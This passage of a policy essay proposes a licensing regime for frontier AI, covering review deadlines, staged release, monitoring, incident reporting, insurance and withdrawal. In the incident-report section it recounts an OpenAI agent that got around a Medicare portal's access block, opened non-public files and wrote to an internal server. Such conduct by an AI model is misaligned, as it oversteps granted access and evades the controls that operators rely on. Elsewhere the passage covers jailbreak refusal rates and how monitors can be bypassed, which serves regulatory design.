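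FINRA's record is a reason for caution. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but, strikingly, labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which may be inclined to find fault because it advises law firms in securities cases, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

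Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because public members can develop their own conflicts of interest. SEC supervision would add little if the agency's staff could not tell a demanding AI test from an easy one. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot lawfully put a company out of business on its own authority. A private body that licensed AI systems might face the same obstacle if it tried to revoke a license.

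Hassabis would make the tests mandatory once they had proved effective, but he gives no date and does not say who would decide. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked for a precise plan for making them mandatory. Without one, companies could stop participating as soon as a test went badly. Hassabis would also exempt all models below the frontier, so a benchmark for general ability could miss the small security agent and the biology model in the earlier example.

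| | Government agency | Licensed private assessors | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Weak in the US today; salaries are a problem | Good, but in a few small organizations | Probably the best, because it could match industry pay |
| Independence | Better from companies than from the president | Poor if developers choose and pay them, fair if the authority does | Poor unless outsiders control the board, the money and the tests |
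| Speed | Slow to set up | Quick to start | Quick to start while companies cooperate |
| Cost | About $35 million a year in the example, from fees or taxes | Similar, plus the cost of supervising them | Companies pay, and may expect something in return |

The best arrangement is probably one where an independent agency makes the licensing decisions, private assessors do much of the testing, and companies pay a compulsory fee. Nguyen and colleagues would also keep industry money away from the people who define "safe" and spend it on shared testing equipment instead. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) similarly argues from the history of finance that an industry body can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

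### From application to decision

The developer of the security agent wants to start selling it on March 1. Under a law with a 60-day limit, its application might go like this:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 1 | The developer submits its safety case, test records and list of planned customers |
| December 11 | The authority replies that the application is incomplete, because the raw logs of the two unexplained probes are missing |
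| December 15 | The developer sends the logs, and the 60 days begin |
| February 13 | The authority sends a draft decision with its reasons |
| February 20 | The developer replies, correcting any errors of fact |
| February 27 | The authority issues its final decision |

The authority should check an application for completeness only once. Frances Kelsey was right to keep restarting the review period for thalidomide, but an official could use the same method to punish a company without ever refusing it a license. If the authority misses its deadline, the model should stay off the market, but the applicant could ask a court to order a decision within two weeks, and the authority could lose its fee.

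Sixty days is feasible only if the tests already exist, since AISI spent five months building just one test, Zero Energy. Hassabis's 30-day limit would be tight for a model with new abilities.

Here the authority might find the evidence for the gateway convincing but give little weight to the shutdown drills, because staff knew the month in advance. It could then grant a license for 20 customers and require unannounced drills before any more can join. Its written reasons should identify which claim lacked adequate support and what evidence would supply it. If the authority refused a license without giving reasons, the company would have to guess at them, as OpenAI and Anthropic had to in June.

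Some reasons for a licensing decision will be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of what the model can do. To contest the classified details, the developer would need a lawyer with a security clearance. An appeal could go first to a panel of outside experts, who would check the tests, and then to a court, which would check whether the authority had followed its own published standard. The model would stay unreleased during the appeal, so the panel should also have a deadline.

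#### The free-speech challenge

A US developer could also argue that requiring a license violates its right to free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because the government required a license to publish the source code of his encryption program. An appeals court panel ruled for him in 1999. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the question stayed partly open.

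The burden of proof is a particular difficulty because an AI license would put it on the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must prove its case and get a court's decision quickly. But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require those safeguards for permits to hold large events in parks, because the permits did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city still needed clear standards and court review.

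A license that depends on whether a system can break into networks is closer to the park permit than to film censorship. One that judged a chatbot's political answers, as China's tests do, would probably fail in court. Open weights are the hardest case because releasing them is a form of publication. A court might treat the file as speech, like Bernstein's code, or as a working machine, since people cannot read billions of parameters the way programmers read source code. Clear standards, short deadlines and a right of appeal would improve the government's chances either way, and would make it harder for officials to favor their friends.

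### Staged release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows what a staged license might require, although the company set the stages itself. Under the plan it published on September 1, the public would get the model without its most advanced cyber functions. A small group of "alpha testers" would get those functions first, and OpenAI would then widen access through Daybreak Blue, a program for people who defend computer systems.

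Restricting who gets these functions matters because the model's own refusals are imperfect. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts at those odds, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has filters that may catch what the model lets through. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky.

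A licensing authority would have to add a rule for moving from one stage to the next. OpenAI's announcement contained no such rule. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a financial reason to move quickly.

The rule of three can help the authority decide how quickly to expand the agent's use. Suppose the security agent's first 20 customers give it 2,000 difficult tasks and it never leaves its scope. Its true rate of violations could still be as high as 3 in 2,000. At that rate, there could be about 30 violations if the next stage brings 20,000 tasks, or about 6 if it brings 4,000. So the authority could let the number of tasks double at each stage, rather than grow tenfold, until the record is long enough to justify a larger step.

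### Monitoring and incident reports

OpenAI planned to release Astra with monitoring software that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review an action before the task continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. The company expected the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work. Customers will complain, so the license should forbid the developer to loosen the monitor without approval. It should also require the developer to keep the full logs, because a user who wants to attack someone will approve every action the monitor flags.

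An incident in Australia shows what can go wrong before anyone files a report. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reported that the agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had reached patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

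OpenAI discovered the breach in August, during a review prompted partly by the attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on September 10. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government's systems had not detected the breach, and the agency that runs the portal took another five days to inform the national cybersecurity center. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described further delays in Canberra.

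The notice came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI didn't know about the breach for at least 44 days, and then took between 10 and 40 days to tell anyone in the government. A 72-hour reporting rule like New York's would have shortened only the delay in reporting. To shorten the delay in detection, a license has to require monitoring that can detect such an action within hours, and the authority has to test that monitoring.

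The license also has to define an incident by what the system did as well as by the damage it caused. A rule that covered only serious harm would have missed the Medicare breach, yet an authority needs to know when an agent tries to get around a refusal. The license could require the developer to report every case in which its system gets past an access control without permission, first in a short notice to the authority and the affected organization within 72 hours, then in a full analysis a month later. Because the breach happened during an internal evaluation, the duty to report must begin before release. Some developers already have controls at that stage. In August, OpenAI described isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger encryption for Astra's parameters.

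### Insurance

A license can require the developer to show that it could pay for the harm its system might cause, for example by buying insurance. Otherwise a start-up could cause a billion dollars of damage, go bankrupt and leave the victims with nothing. Insurance also gives the insurer a reason to inspect the system, and gives the developer a reason to make it safer if riskier systems have higher premiums.

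Requiring insurance works poorly for the largest disasters. In the earlier example, the security agent had a 2 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster, so a fair premium for full cover would be at least $200 million. Few insurers would sell such a policy, because they have no past losses to calculate the 2 percent from. If the license required cover of only $500 million, the fair premium would drop to about $10 million, but the victims or the government would bear the other $9.5 billion. The premium would then give the developer almost no reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

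Nuclear insurance offers a partial solution. Each large US reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial interest in its competitors' safety. But only a handful of frontier companies would share the cost, and they might press the authority to keep new competitors out. Insurance can help pay victims, but it cannot replace the examination, as some opponents of an "FDA for AI" would like it to, because no premium can be accurate until somebody has examined the system.

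### Renewal and changes to the model

A license should expire unless the developer renews it, because better tests and new jailbreaks can undermine the safety case even if the model hasn't changed. A year is a reasonable first term for a frontier system. At renewal, the developer would repeat the tests using the best current methods and account for every incident and false alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model at one point in time, because models change so quickly. That is sensible for routine updates but not enough on its own, because an inspector who checks only the process may approve a dangerous product, as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP's implants. The authority should also examine the model at random times and after any change that undermines a claim in the safety case.

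| Change | What the developer should have to do |
|---|---|
| A newly trained model, even under the same product name | Apply again |
| Retraining under a plan the authority has approved, with all test results inside the agreed limits | Report the results, then release |
| Retraining after which any dangerous ability improves beyond those limits | Apply again |
| A tool that gives the system new reach, such as email or payments | Get approval for the tool |
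| A weaker filter, monitor or approval step | Get approval first |
| Much more computation per task, or many more copies working together | Repeat the capability tests; get approval if they show a new ability |
| A new type of customer or a new use | Get approval for the next stage |
| Publication of the weights | Apply for a separate license |
| An urgent repair that only tightens a safeguard | Make it at once and report it within three days |
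| A new price or screen design | Nothing |

A developer that learns of a jailbreak should be allowed to fix it immediately instead of leaving it open for 60 days. The authority can check afterward that the fix did only what the developer claimed.

### Do licenses protect the companies that hold them?

All these conditions cost money, and a company that can afford them may welcome them if its rivals cannot. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

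Tom Wheeler makes the fullest argument in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). As chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, he ran a program of more than three million radio-frequency licenses. Broadcasting licenses were originally meant to prevent interference and to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. Over time, he writes, the industry got those duties weakened or removed, and the licenses came to protect the businesses that held them, which turned their economic power into political power.

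The comparison is imperfect because an AI authority could license every developer that met the conditions, whereas each radio license prevents other stations from using the same frequency in the same place. The cost of licensing could still exclude small companies, but the law can reduce it by charging fees in proportion to revenue, paying for shared testing tools and exempting systems without dangerous abilities. Wheeler's account of how the duties eroded is harder to answer. AI companies will have the same reasons to lobby, and every year without a disaster will make the conditions look less necessary. Publishing each decision to relax a condition, with the reasons and the names of those who asked for it, would at least let the public see how the conditions are being weakened.

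Wheeler also argues that licensing is insufficient as the main remedy. Fraud, discrimination and fake videos do not require a frontier model, so licensing a few large developers would do little about them. He wants a new federal agency to enforce standards for the effects of all AI, much as the FCC limited radio signals from consumer products, including a talking Elmo doll. He is right about those harms, and ordinary law should deal with them. But an agency that acts on effects has to wait for them, which is a poor way to handle an attack on thousands of networks. Licensing the few systems that could cause such an attack is a reasonable addition to his standards.

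### Suspension and withdrawal

The authority needs the power to suspend a license at once, as California did with Cruise, because it cannot wait for a hearing while an agent is attacking strangers' computers. This power should have limits that the Fable 5 suspension lacked. The law could require a senior official to sign a written order that identifies the danger, and the order could lapse after 14 days unless a court extended it. The order should also be as narrow as the danger allows. If the security agent's gateway has a flaw, the authority could block the agent's outside connections but let it keep repairing the networks it is already in.

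A sudden shutdown can harm the people who depend on the system. A hospital that has given its network security to an AI agent may have no staff left who can do the work, and publicly announcing the suspension would tell attackers that the hospital has lost this protection. Applicants should therefore have to submit a plan for switching the system off. They could keep the previous licensed version ready for use if it does not have the same fault. They could also give customers a month to move after a non-urgent withdrawal and set aside money to pay people to take over.

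These plans also make the threat of withdrawal believable. If half the country's hospitals would stop working without a system, no authority will dare to withdraw its license, and the developer will know it. Smaller penalties are easier to threaten believably because they don't shut the system down. The authority could freeze the number of customers, remove a tool or move the system back a stage. It could reserve permanent withdrawal for a developer that lied in its application, hid an incident, or can no longer support its safety case after a fair chance to repair it. After permanent withdrawal, the developer would have to stop the service, trace anything the system had left on other people's computers, and keep one sealed copy for investigators.

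None of this works once a developer has published the weights. The authority can order websites to remove the file and forbid companies to offer the model as a service, but it cannot reach the copies on private machines. Wheeler's FCC had a similar problem with pirate radio stations, such as one run from a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Its inspectors could trace the stations by their signals, but a model running on a private computer emits none. In 2024 Wheeler described the freely available models as smaller and less powerful than those of the large companies. By July 2026, however, Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly equaled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

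A country can at least require its own developers to host a model before publishing its weights. It could have them offer the model on their own servers for six months or a year, while the authority can still suspend it. During that time, testers would try to fine-tune copies for harmful purposes, the way a stranger would after downloading the weights. If they succeed, the developer can keep selling access to the hosted model but should not get a license to publish the weights.
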